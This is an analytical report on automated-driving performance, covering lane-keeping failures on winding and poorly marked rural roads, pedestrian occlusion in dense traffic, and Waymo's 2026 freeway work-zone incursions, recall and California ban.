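Without a warning sign before a bend, the car has to work out a safe speed from the curve and from how far it can see. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres and a hedge 3 metres inside the car's path, the sensors can see about 49 metres along the road (the square root of 8 × 100 × 3). A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from 71 km/h. If the road is only one car wide, an oncoming driver needs half of that distance to stop, so the safe speed drops to 48 km/h. Without a centre line to show which case applies, the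 car has to estimate the width of the road.

A driverless car may also need remote help, for example when a fallen branch blocks the lane, and that requires a mobile signal. Without a signal, it has to stop and wait, possibly just beyond a blind bend on a road without a shoulder. García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues treat such stops as inevitable in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* and look at how road design can provide safe places for them.

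### Two cars in Valencia

The most detailed road test of bends is reported in *A Bayesian approach to planning support on two-lane rural roads* (López, Moll and colleagues, 2026), from the Universitat Politècnica de València. One driver took a 2018 Audi Q2 and a 2022 Volkswagen Tiguan, both with Level 2 driver assistance, along three two-lane roads in Valencia province, the CV-50, CV-35 and CV-345, at the posted speed limit. The test covered 159 km, counting both directions. Cameras with GPS filmed the dashboard to show where the system switched itself off.

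The researchers divided the roads into 33 stretches and measured the share of each that the car drove with the system on. They did not report the number of disengagements. Two cars drove each stretch in both directions, which made 132 measurements, but the researchers lost two to recording failures.

Their main measure of geometry is the curvature change rate, which is the sum of all the angles the road turns through, left or right, divided by its length. It is given in gon per kilometre. A gon is a hundredth of a right angle, so a road with 100 gon per kilometre turns through a total of one right angle every kilometre.

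The system stayed on throughout many stretches. Ordinary regression handles such data badly because it can predict shares above 100%, so the study used a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each effect. The model separately estimates the chance that the system is on for all or none of a stretch and the average share on the remaining stretches. The estimated share with the system on was over 90% on stretches below 100 gon per kilometre and under 25% on those above 400, where the plausible range was 13% to 37%.

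The average radius of the bends mattered much less than how winding the road was. By the model's coefficients, the system is on for about 80% of the length of a partly engaged stretch with average geometry. Making the stretch one standard deviation more winding lowers that to 56%, while increasing the average radius by one standard deviation raises it only to 84%, and the plausible range for the radius effect includes zero.

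Tight bends can still cause problems, and the curvature change rate already reflects them. An average radius doesn't show how many bends there are. Two of the stretches have average radii of 300 and 283 metres, but one turns through 34 gon per kilometre and the other through 146. A single sharp bend between long straights affects the system over only a short distance.

Only two of the 33 stretches exceed 400 gon per kilometre, and together they are 3 km long, so the figure for very winding roads is based on little driving. The markings were generally good, and the researchers excluded disengagements that they suspected poor markings had caused. Their results therefore show how bends affect lane keeping on well-marked roads.

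López and colleagues think that roads that turn through 100 to 250 gon per kilometre are the most dangerous, because the system works for 60% to 90% of the way and drivers stop expecting it to switch off. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure how ordinary drivers respond.

### One bend at 70 km/h

The most winding stretch is 1.7 km long, with an average bend radius of 101 metres and a speed limit of 70 km/h. The sideways acceleration a car needs in a bend is its speed squared divided by the radius. At 70 km/h (19.4 m/s), this is 3.8 m/s² on an average bend. If the road is banked by 7%, gravity supplies about 0.7 m/s² and the tyres must supply the other 3.1 m/s². UN Regulation 79, under which European authorities approve lane-keeping systems, caps the sideways acceleration these systems may use at 3 m/s². A car taking an average bend at the speed limit is therefore just over the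 cap if the road is banked and well over it if not.

A human driver would slow down a little. On a flat bend of this radius, the car would reach the cap at 63 km/h, but the systems in the Valencia test stayed on only above 65 km/h, so no speed would satisfy both limits. With 7% banking, the system could work between 65 and 69 km/h. The Tiguan slows for difficult geometry, but if it slows too much, it falls below the speeds at which its system works.

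A manufacturer can also set its limit on lateral acceleration below the legal one. García, Camacho-Torregrosa and Padovani (2020) tested an earlier Level 2 car in *Examining the effect of road horizontal alignment on the speed*. López and colleagues report that the car's system usually switched off on bends with a radius under 450 metres. Even at 100 km/h, a 450-metre bend requires only 1.7 metres per second squared of lateral acceleration.

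The steering can also fall behind while the system is still on. In Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 drifted 1.2 metres towards the outside of a sharp left-hand bend because its sideways acceleration did not build up as fast as the road curved. The researchers suspect built-in limits on steering force or on how fast the wheel can turn. Across their recordings, drift grew steadily with curvature, but the fitted trend adds only about 17 centimetres of drift on a bend with a 50-metre radius. The Ioniq drifted far more than that, which is consistent with a car reaching a limit. Skilled human drivers often move towards the inside of a bend first to leave room for drift, whereas the systems keep to the centre of the lane.

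A small increase in speed can take a car with driver assistance out of its lane in a bend. UDV, the accident research body of the German insurers, tested this on a closed track with Austrian and Swiss partners and published the results in *Assisted Driving Functions (L2) on rural roads* (2026). Volunteers followed another car for about 15 laps at 60 km/h with driver assistance on. The car in front then sped up to 70 km/h, and in a right-hand bend the volunteer's car moved partly into the oncoming lane. Going from 60 to 70 km/h raises the sideways acceleration needed in a bend by 36%. Across the project's three track scenarios, well over half of the volunteers made errors.

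Before the track test, the researchers drove three electric cars on public roads around Lake Constance and logged 262 events in which the driver had to step in or would have driven differently, about one every five minutes. Of these, 139 happened on rural roads. In 48 of the rural events, the car left its lane in a bend, half the time towards oncoming traffic and half towards the roadside. Sometimes the lane centring had switched off in the bend without alerting the driver.

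### When the lines are worn

UDV rated roads with both edge and centre lines as highly suitable for driver assistance, and roads with only one kind of line as suitable with limitations. It rated unmarked roads as unsuitable because it did not expect the systems to switch on there. So today's driver assistance usually fails on unmarked roads by not starting, which causes no crash and probably leaves no video. Worn or partial lines are more dangerous because the system can start and then lose them. UDV saw cars steer towards the middle of the road when they failed to recognise the markings.

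In the OpenLKA recordings from Florida, a car drifted 0.8 metres where the edge lines had worn away. In another test, on a closed section of road, Wang and colleagues did not intervene as a car took a sharp bend with worn lines. The car crossed into the oncoming lane and was heading off the road.

Narrow lanes leave less room for such errors. García and Camacho-Torregrosa (2020), in *Influence of Lane Width on Semi-Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, found that the human always had to steer in lanes narrower than 2.5 metres, and that the system could always steer in lanes wider than 2.75 metres. A car 1.85 metres wide has about 32 centimetres to spare on each side in a 2.5-metre lane.

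Drivers can't rely on the dashboard to show when the system no longer detects the lane lines. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, studied 11 hours of driving in 13 production models on many kinds of road. Since outsiders can't see what a carmaker's camera detects, the team compared three signals: the lane status on the dashboard, the confidence of a separate camera system covering the same road, and whether the driver steered firmly within the next three seconds. They used the pattern of agreement among the three to estimate how often each was right.

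By this estimate, the dashboard reported only 47% of the seconds when the markings were hard to perceive, compared with 80% for the separate system. In half of the episodes when the separate system had low confidence, the dashboard never reported a problem. Sometimes the dashboard showed nothing wrong while the separate system had low confidence and the driver wasn't steering. Over the next three seconds, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more than when the two systems agreed. The 47% is a rough figure because the method assumes that the signals make independent mistakes, which is doubtful for two cameras filming the same faded paint through the same rain.

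### Driving without lines or a detailed map

MapLite, a 2018 research system from MIT, drove a car on unpaved country roads in Massachusetts without relying on signs or markings. It took the route from a simple road map and used GPS only for a rough position. The software picked a goal within sight, found the road edges with a laser scanner by assuming that the road is flatter than the ground beside it, and planned a path to that goal. Its developers did not consider it reliable enough for mountain roads, where the height changes sharply.

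Newer work replaces the flatness assumption with trained networks. One network in *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) plans a path along off-road tracks from a rough GPS route. Its paths ended an average of 2.1 metres from where the human driver went, and 63% stayed within 2 metres of the driver's path. A 2-metre error may be acceptable on a track with open ground on both sides, but it is more than the width of a car. *See Less, Drive Better* (2026) reports that a network trained in simulation followed the lane on a real rural road in a park, in daylight, but gives no failure rate.

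A neural network can learn one road very well. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a car that steers along a 450-metre city street without lane markings, using a network trained on 150 drives and 292,000 images from the same street. Rural areas have thousands of kilometres of road that nobody will record so thoroughly.

Mapping the road in advance doesn't fully solve the problem, because the car still has to find its position on the map. In *Boreas Road Trip*, Lisus, Papais and colleagues (2026) drove the same routes repeatedly, built a map from one drive and tried to match later drives to it, using radar or a laser scanner. They counted a drive as a success if the position error stayed below 3 metres both along and across the road.

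| Route | Radar | Laser scanner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suburbs and industrial areas | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Farmland | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Forest | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The farmland had few landmarks, and some were plants and farm machinery that changed in the month between recording days. On half of the farm drives, the researchers also followed a car that raised clouds of dust. Radar's average sideways error was 40 centimetres on the farm route, compared with 6 centimetres in the built-up areas. Radar matched every forest drive and the scanner matched every farm drive, so a car with both might have handled both routes if its software could identify the more reliable sensor.

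The software's settings were tuned on suburban and industrial roads and deliberately left unchanged, so better tuning might help. Both sensors also did badly in a highway tunnel and failed on every drive along an elevated highway, where the walls look the same for long stretches. The difficulty is a shortage of distinctive, lasting objects, which is common in the countryside but also occurs elsewhere.

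### Few cars to hit, and few records

Robotaxi records contain almost no evidence about rural roads without signs or markings, because the fleets work in cities and on nearby freeways. Driverless lorry records don't help either, because the lorries run on only a few highways, as Roberts (2026) describes in *Driverless 18‑wheelers are on a few highways*. Waabi, a Canadian company, says its truck drove 300 miles without interventions on a route its system had never practised, according to MATR's *This Canadian Robotrucker Says Its AI Now Drives Highways Without Advance Training* (2026). The run is evidence that not every route needs advance preparation, but it was on highways.

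Cars with driver assistance are used on country roads, but records of their use there are also sparse. López and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,001 crashes of automated cars, which found that 67% happened on highways and the rest in urban areas, and note that nobody has studied such crashes on rural roads. Drivers also tend to switch the system off where it might fail. In the field trial reported in *Use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation on horizontal curves*, drivers of one model were 71.6% less likely to use adaptive cruise control on the sharpest freeway bends, those with a radius under about 700 metres, than on straight or nearly straight sections.

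Rural roads are arguably easier for automated driving systems because they have few pedestrians, few signals and little traffic to predict. UDV found that the systems it tested largely worked on well-equipped rural roads, but it answered with a clear "No" when asked whether people should use them on rural roads in general. Rural roads made up 67% of its route but only 53% of the events, which partly supports the view that they are easier. If the cars drove every part of the route equally often, they had a little over half as many events per kilometre on rural roads as on the motorways and built-up roads combined. That comparison leaves out how serious the events were, and roads where the systems would not switch on could not add to the count.

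In Great Britain in 2025, rural roads carried 45% of the traffic but had 60% of the road deaths, according to the official figures in Get Driving Test Ready's *Learning to Drive on Rural Roads* (2026). That is about 1.8 times as many deaths per mile driven as on all other roads. If automated driving eliminated speeding and drunk driving, it would prevent some of those crashes, but the car would still have to stay in its lane.

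Light traffic also makes errors easy to miss. The quietest of the Valencia roads carries 1,307 vehicles a day, or about 41 an hour in each direction if spread over 16 hours. With traffic moving at 70 km/h, a car meets an oncoming vehicle roughly every 44 seconds. If it drifts over the centre line for three seconds in a bend, it has about a 1 in 15 chance of meeting one. A car that drifted like this once a day would meet oncoming traffic about twice a month, at a closing speed of 140 km/h.

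## Dense traffic and what it hides from the sensors

In a traffic jam, the backs and sides of other vehicles fill most of a car's view. The video study, Xiang, Zhang and Yan's *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), linked crowded roads to emergency braking and attributed the link to congestion's effect on computer vision. Tests on recorded images show that objects are harder to detect when others partly hide them. But when engineers drove five cars with driver assistance through Los Angeles traffic in 2024, the cars braked too little far more often than they braked unnecessarily.

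### Hidden, cut off and crowded together

A detector is a network that draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. Occlusion, when one object hides another from the sensors, removes some of the information a detector uses. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) ran a widely used camera detector on KITTI, a collection of German street images. The detector missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely hidden ones.

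*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that detectors performed worst when something, such as a parked car, hid a person's lower body. They also missed people seen from the side more often than people facing towards or away from the camera, and someone about to cross in front of a car is usually side-on to it.

Older detectors had the same weakness. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) lists models from 2018 to 2021 with average miss rates of about 9% to 11% for pedestrians who were at least 65% visible, and 47% to 53% for the rest. Those figures come from different images and a different measure than the KITTI result, so comparing them doesn't show how much detectors have improved. *Objective Bicycle Occlusion Level Classification using a Deformable Parts-Based Model* (2025) also notes that benchmarks tend to grade occlusion by eye into a few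 levels.

A detector that finds a half-hidden person may still misjudge their position. Software can estimate distance from the height of the box drawn around the person, or with a network that estimates the depth of each pixel. For one occluded pedestrian, Onyenweaku and colleagues got 20.8 metres from the box height and 13.6 metres from the depth network, which had picked up the object in front. They used this disagreement as a warning that a pedestrian is hidden. Given one heavily hidden pedestrian and one visible one, the method identifies the hidden one 91% of the time, but only 78% if that person is partly hidden. A car could slow down in response to the warning even if it can't see any more of the person.

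Crowding can also make a detector merge people who stand close together. Many detectors propose several boxes for each object, then delete any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one by more than a set share of their combined area, often half. At a threshold of half, two people of equal size whose boxes are 60 centimetres wide count as one person if they stand less than 20 centimetres apart across the image. Some newer detectors skip this step, but the network can still fail to separate neighbours. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) shows a baseline network responding to a dense crowd with one diffuse blob instead of a separate response for each person. The same network responded weakly or not at all to partly visible people at the edge of the image.

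Cars in the next lane are also often at the edge of a camera's view. Their near sides are about 2.6 metres to the side of a camera in the middle of the car, so a forward camera with a 50-degree view sees only the part of that side more than 5.6 metres ahead. With a 120-degree view, the distance is 1.5 metres. Cars with cameras all round can combine the views, but *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier finding that position errors concentrate where neighbouring views overlap. A car about to cut in may be in that overlap.

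To estimate speed, the software also has to follow an object from frame to frame, and it can lose the object when another vehicle passes in front. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) describes a camera on a bicycle that recorded 308 of 315 overtaking vehicles. In four of the seven misses, or about 1% of all the vehicles, a nearer vehicle blocked the view for so long that the software had too little tracking history to confirm the farther one.

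Tests that vary the traffic are harder to interpret. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) ran four detectors on generated scenes with emergency vehicles, scoring them from 0 to 1 for finding objects without false alarms. The detectors averaged 0.42 when the emergency vehicle drove between two queues, and 0.63 in one of the red-light scenes, where the other vehicles stood in ordinary lanes. Each type of scene had only one base version for this test, so density, vehicle positions and other details all differed at once between the two scenes.

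### Lane lines in a queue

The car in front hides the lane lines beyond it. If a camera is in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, and the car in front is 1.8 metres wide with its rear bumper 7 metres away, the camera can see the lane lines for only about 14 metres. Broken lines on US freeways usually repeat every 12 metres, so the camera may see a single dash. When the car in front is 32 metres away, the camera can see 62 metres of line, or about five dashes.

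Lane detectors have improved in crowded scenes but still do worse there than in normal ones. On CULane, a standard set of road images, the network in *GFSR* (2026) has an F1 score of 94.3% on normal scenes and 80.2% on crowded ones. An early network scored 90.6% and 69.7% on the same test, so the gap has shrunk from 21 points to 14.

The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that CULane's annotators drew lane lines even where cars covered them or the road had no paint. The crowded score therefore gives a network credit for guessing where a person would have drawn a hidden line. A car in a queue has to make the same kind of guess, but the annotator's line may be inaccurate.

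### A pedestrian behind a stopped van

A car passes a stopped van with a gap of 1 metre between them, and a pedestrian walks out just in front of the van at 1.5 metres per second. When the car is 12 metres away, a sensor in its middle can detect less than 10 centimetres of the pedestrian's route in front of the van. A longer-range sensor would detect no more, because the van blocks the view. The pedestrian appears at about the moment they draw level with the van's side, two-thirds of a second before they reach the car's path.

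A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 20.7 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 9.1 metres from 30 km/h. If a pedestrian appears closer than that, steps into the car's path and freezes, the car hits them, unless it is so close that its front passes before they reach its path.

| Speed | Gap to the van | The car hits the pedestrian if they appear |
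| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 km/h | 1 m | 9.2 to 20.7 m ahead |
| 50 km/h | 2 m | 16.1 to 20.7 m ahead |
| 30 km/h | 1 m | 5.5 to 9.1 m ahead |
| 30 km/h | 2 m | 8.7 to 9.1 m ahead |

In the last row, the danger zone is less than half a metre long, and the car would hit the pedestrian at no more than 9 km/h. The car can reduce the risk in advance by slowing down and leaving more room, neither of which requires seeing the pedestrian sooner.

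Detection speed still matters once the pedestrian is in view. If a pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h with a 1-metre gap, the car hits them at about 40 km/h. If the detector needs another 0.3 seconds because only a head and one shoulder are visible, the impact speed rises to 48 km/h.

Something very similar happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign near a primary school. A nine-year-old got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and a large SUV. A driverless Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone braked but hit her, causing minor injuries.

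Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to under 6 mph at impact. At the braking rate in the example, about half a metre more road would have been enough to stop. Waymo estimates from its model that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. But the modelled driver starts with the robotaxi's speed and position, so the comparison covers only the emergency braking and leaves out whether a careful person would have passed that queue more slowly at drop-off time. NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash to examine whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the time and place (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

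### What lidar adds

Lidar, the laser scanner on most robotaxis, measures distances directly, but its beams can't pass through a van either. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) tested this by recording a car driving past four roadside lidar configurations, with and without a stationary vehicle in the way. In all four, the hidden car came back into view at about the same point, 8.9 metres along, give or take half a metre. The positions of the sensor and the obstacle determined when it reappeared.

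Combining cameras with lidar helps most when only one of them has a problem. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025), researchers artificially blocked the sensors of a system that can use both. On lidar alone, its detection score fell from 64.7 to 56.9 with 60% occlusion. With clean lidar and blocked cameras, the combined system still scored 65.7, only slightly below its normal result. The combination therefore helps a car with dirt on a camera lens, but it helps less when a van is in the way, because the cameras and lidar view the road from nearly the same spot and the van blocks both.

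Benchmark rules can leave out the worst cases. nuScenes, a large set of drives recorded with cameras, lidar and radar, grades how visible each object is to the cameras. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the official score excludes any object that produced no lidar or radar return. This is a fair way to score a detector, but failing to detect a pedestrian completely hidden behind a van will often not count as a miss. A high score is therefore a poor measure of the danger in the Santa Monica case.

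### Five cars in Los Angeles traffic

In 2024, the US motoring organisation AAA tested five cars with driver assistance on freeways around Los Angeles, covering 1,708 miles at an average of 21 mph (*ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation*, 2025). The drivers marked 533 events that they judged abnormal or unsafe, an average of one every 3.2 miles or nine minutes, and took over in 85% of them.

Three of the cars (a Honda, a Mazda and a Volkswagen) required hands on the wheel. The other two (a Ford and a Lexus) allowed hands-off driving on freeways that their makers had mapped.

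| Event | Total | Hands-on cars, per 100 miles | Hands-off cars, per 100 miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor response to a car cutting in | 199 | 15.0 | 6.7 |
| Poor lane centring | 151 | 11.9 | 4.4 |
| No restart after a stop | 71 | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| Steering or speed control switched off | 57 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Too little braking | 43 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Other | 12 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Cut-ins leave very little room between cars. At 21 mph, a one-second gap is 9.4 metres, so a car 4.8 metres long that merges into the middle of it leaves just over 2 metres at each end. AAA set four of the cars to their shortest following distance because longer settings had led to too many cut-ins in trial runs. The shorter distance reduced the number of cut-ins but left the systems less time to respond to each one. An attentive driver might ease off when the other car starts to drift over, but a system that waits until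 the car is in its lane has to brake harder.

AAA's counts describe what the cars did, so they can't show whether a system failed to detect the merging car or detected it and responded late. The lane-centring errors are easier to link to queued cars blocking the sensors' view. AAA suggests that hidden lane markings may have contributed, and the hands-off cars, which can use a map as well as lane markings, had far fewer of these errors. However, the cars differ in much more than their maps. The Mazda alone produced 218 of the 437 hands-on events, but even the worse of the two hands-off cars had about half as many events per mile as the best hands-on car.

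The restart failures probably have little to do with vision, because many systems are designed to wait for the driver to press a button or the accelerator after a stop of more than a few seconds. The hands-off cars also prompted the driver to take the wheel 126 times. AAA left these prompts out of the comparison because steering and speed control kept working. Including them would raise the hands-off total from 14 to 32 per 100 miles, closer to the 43 for the hands-on cars.

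Needless braking accounted for at most 12 of the 533 events, because it falls under "other" along with poor acceleration and merging problems.

### Braking for nothing

The largest record of needless braking, NHTSA's phantom-braking inquiry into Teslas, mostly concerns open roads. The inquiry covered an estimated 695,000 cars, and NHTSA closed it on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, and many described sunny weather and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and NHTSA found no collisions.

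NHTSA also noted that some of Tesla's data was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar plus cameras to cameras alone. Radar could have confirmed that the road ahead was clear, so the timing suggests that the switch may have caused the braking, but NHTSA did not conclude that it did. NHTSA closed the case without ruling out a defect.

Even if traffic doesn't cause such braking, it affects how dangerous the braking is. If a car loses 15 mph in two seconds, a driver behind who keeps a steady speed gets about 7 metres closer and is still closing at 15 mph when the braking ends. At 65 mph, a driver one second behind starts with a gap of 29 metres, while one half a second behind starts with 14 or 15.

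### More traffic, more braking

The video study could not separate the effect of worse vision from the effect of more reasons to brake, and more reasons to brake can have a large effect on their own. A system that brakes sharply for one cut-in in 20, wherever it drives, would do so once every 200 miles on a quiet motorway with a cut-in every 10 miles. In heavy traffic with two cut-ins every mile, it would do so once every 10 miles, or 20 times as often, with identical perception. AAA's test can't rule this out, because its drivers had a button for especially good performance but did not log every ordinary cut-in.

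Low speeds can also make poor vision look harmless. With the reaction time and braking from the van example, a car needs 11 metres to stop from 21 mph and 75 metres from 65 mph. A car that first detects a stopped vehicle 30 metres away can stop comfortably at 21 mph in a jam but cannot stop in time at 65 mph on a clear motorway.

AAA's older results don't isolate the effect of traffic either. In 2020 its researchers found a problem about every 8 miles over 4,000 miles of ordinary roads, according to Automotive Fleet's *AAA Test* (2020). The rate in Los Angeles was two and a half times as high, but the cars, the roads and the definition of a problem all differed between the two tests. A proper test would send the same car past the same objects with and without traffic, and record what it detected each time. The roadside lidar researchers did this for a single hidden car.

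## Work zones: what deployed cars have done

The video study called roadworks a difficult setting but had no variable for them. Firmer evidence came in 2026. In just under seven months, 16 driverless Waymo cars drove into closed stretches of freeway, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, and California barred the company from the state's freeways.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and its first known failure at a freeway work zone came five months later. The industry had expected freeways to be the easy part because they have no jaywalkers or unprotected left turns, according to Andrew Hawkins of The Verge, quoted in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

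| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into a work zone |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into a work zone |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into a closed lane |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame | 3 | Entered a construction closure |
| 6 November | I-280, San Francisco | 1 | Tried to pass police cars holding back traffic |

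### Phoenix and the Bay Area

According to Waymo's recall report on the spring events to the US regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026), the Phoenix work zones were planned in advance, but the cars did not recognise the signs that closed the ramps. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April, nine days after the first car missed the signs and one day after the next five did. It restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced "operational mitigations", which included better awareness of freeway closures.

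The safety expert Philip Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, takes this to mean measures such as keeping cars out of mapped work zones. Routing cars around a work zone can protect even a car that would miss every sign, but it depends on an accurate list of closures. If a crew scheduled to close a lane at 10 pm puts out its cones at 9:30, the map shows the lane as open for half an hour. If a robotaxi comes by every five minutes, six of them must rely on their own perception alone during that time.

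The cars that failed on 18 May were driving next to a coned-off lane and entered it between the cones. Waymo does not say whether its map listed those closures.

One of the seven was carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée back to San Francisco. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, gives Slade's account. The car swerved through the cones, accelerated to highway speed in the closed lane and wove past a truck and workers, while highway patrol officers sounded their sirens and shouted at it to stop. Slade pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the highway on its own.

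SFist (2026) reports that a second video from Slade showed a remote operator taking over before the trouble began. Waymo's recall report does not mention remote workers in its account of the events. It would be useful to know what role they played, because a remote worker's wrong answer sent a Waymo past a stopped school bus in January.

The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and that week Waymo announced a pause in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. According to the recall report, the committee acted on "these and other events", so there may have been more than 13 events.

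### Two causes that look the same from the roadside

Waymo says its software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It blames the Phoenix events on a failure to recognise the closures, but does not say how many of the Bay Area cars had each problem.

A made-up planner shows how the two can combine. It gives each option a penalty and picks the option with the lowest. Braking hard behind a queue has a penalty of 80 points. Driving in a closed lane has a penalty of 150 points, multiplied by the software's confidence that the lane is closed. If the cones are hard to make out and the confidence is 40%, the penalty for the closed lane is 60 points, so the car drives through the cones. At 90% confidence the penalty is 135 points, so the car brakes.

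Suppose the engineers had set the closed-lane penalty at 70 instead of 150. The car would then enter the lane even if it were certain that the lane was closed. Better recognition would not help, so the engineers would have to raise the penalty. Raising it to 150 would not help the car with 40% confidence, which already had that penalty. A bystander would see both cars enter the closed lane and could not tell that the causes were different.

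Ranking other freeway hazards highly makes sense, because an unsure car can slow to walking pace on a city street but may be hit from behind at 65 mph if it stops in a freeway lane. Waymo does not name the hazards its cars were avoiding, but Koopman suggests the cars may have been getting around backed-up traffic. This is plausible because queues tend to form where cones narrow the road. The work zone itself would then create the hazard that the car enters the closed lane to avoid.

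Waymo's school-bus recall, six months earlier, also came from a wrong ranking.

### The June update

Waymo started installing its remedy, new software, on 16 June, according to the amended report of 2 July, and finished on 29 June. Its first filing with NHTSA, on 17 June, described the remedy in a single sentence, and Koopman concluded that the company had not yet identified one.

The update improved the car's recognition of freeway work zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a work zone, and improved its response to emergency vehicles there. Separately, Waymo changed how it identifies planned closures and gave its remote workers more ability to help a car that has entered one.

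Slowing down limits the harm when the other changes fail, but a car won't slow down for a work zone it doesn't detect. A car that needs 75 metres to stop from 65 mph, as in the earlier traffic example, needs only 25 metres from 35 mph. If a worker stepped out 40 metres ahead, only the slower car would stop in time. Waymo has not given the speed it uses.

The recall report dates the point when Waymo "began to resume freeway operations" to 25 June, but public rides did not return until 29 July, starting in Phoenix for passengers who had joined an interest list, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Waymo said then that the Bay Area and Los Angeles would follow within days, as Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*. Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall* quotes a company statement that service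 would resume everywhere, "including areas with construction".

By November Waymo was also using freeways in Austin, which had not been among the cities in the May pause.

### November and the California ban

The three cars on US 101 entered their closure on 5 November, 14 weeks after public freeway rides resumed. The I-280 event the next day instead involved a traffic break, in which California Highway Patrol cars hold back all lanes. A Waymo tried to get past. Footage shows an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

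The June update may not have covered this situation, because it improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and police can run a traffic break far from any cones. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, had already written in July of "a clear pattern" of automated cars interfering with police, firefighters and paramedics, and had rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare.

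On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from driverless rides and testing on the state's freeways, in an order made public on the 17th (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). A DMV spokesman told KQED that the driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people and equipment were at work (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026).

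Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, although the DMV has no authority there. It still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Before the ban is lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV has set no date, and Waymo's freeway rides were still suspended on 30 November.

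The ban restricts the cars' operational design domain by road type, but the weakness could still matter on city streets, which have roadworks too.

### Did the June update work?

Three more cars entered a closure after the update, so it did not eliminate the problem. It is much harder to tell whether the update made such failures rarer.

Cars in a fleet share software and maps, so a closure that one car fails to handle will probably cause others to fail too. It therefore makes more sense to count dates with failures than cars. Three such dates occurred in about 26 weeks of public freeway service before the May pause. At that rate, the 14 weeks before 5 November would have had 1.6 on average. Even if the update did nothing, there was roughly a 50% chance of one or none, which would be at least as good as the actual record.

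The chance of another bad date would still have been about 55% if the update had halved the rate, and about 15% if it had cut the rate by 90%. The one bad date in November is therefore some evidence that the update hadn't nearly eliminated the problem, but it isn't enough to tell whether the update was useless or moderately effective.

Even this comparison is fair only if the cars met as many closures in the autumn as in the spring. The only published figure on exposure is Waymo's statement in May that its cars safely pass construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, or about 2.6 times per recalled car. At 10,000 a day, the cars would have made 380,000 passes over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, with 13 known failures, or one failure in 29,000 passes. But the figure covers all construction zones, and most are probably on city streets. If only one pass in a thousand was at a closed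 freeway lane or ramp, the cars would have failed at one in 29 of those.

The records for the two periods also come from different sources. Waymo listed the spring events in a recall report, including some that had not been in the news. Accounts of the November events come from the DMV and a video, and there could have been other, unpublished events over the summer.

A repeat failure can have a different cause from the first, as the January school-bus case showed. The cars on US 101 may have failed to recognise the closure, recognised it but gave something else priority, or followed an outdated map. Waymo and the DMV have not given a cause in their public statements.

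### Waymo's defence and the dispute over quick fixes

Waymo says the US 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and calls the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Its recall report lists no collisions in the spring either.

None of the 16 incursions led to a collision, but 16 are too few to show that entering a closure is safe. Even if each had carried a 17% risk of a collision, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none. This calculation assumes the incursions were independent. If cars followed each other into the same closure, the real uncertainty is larger.

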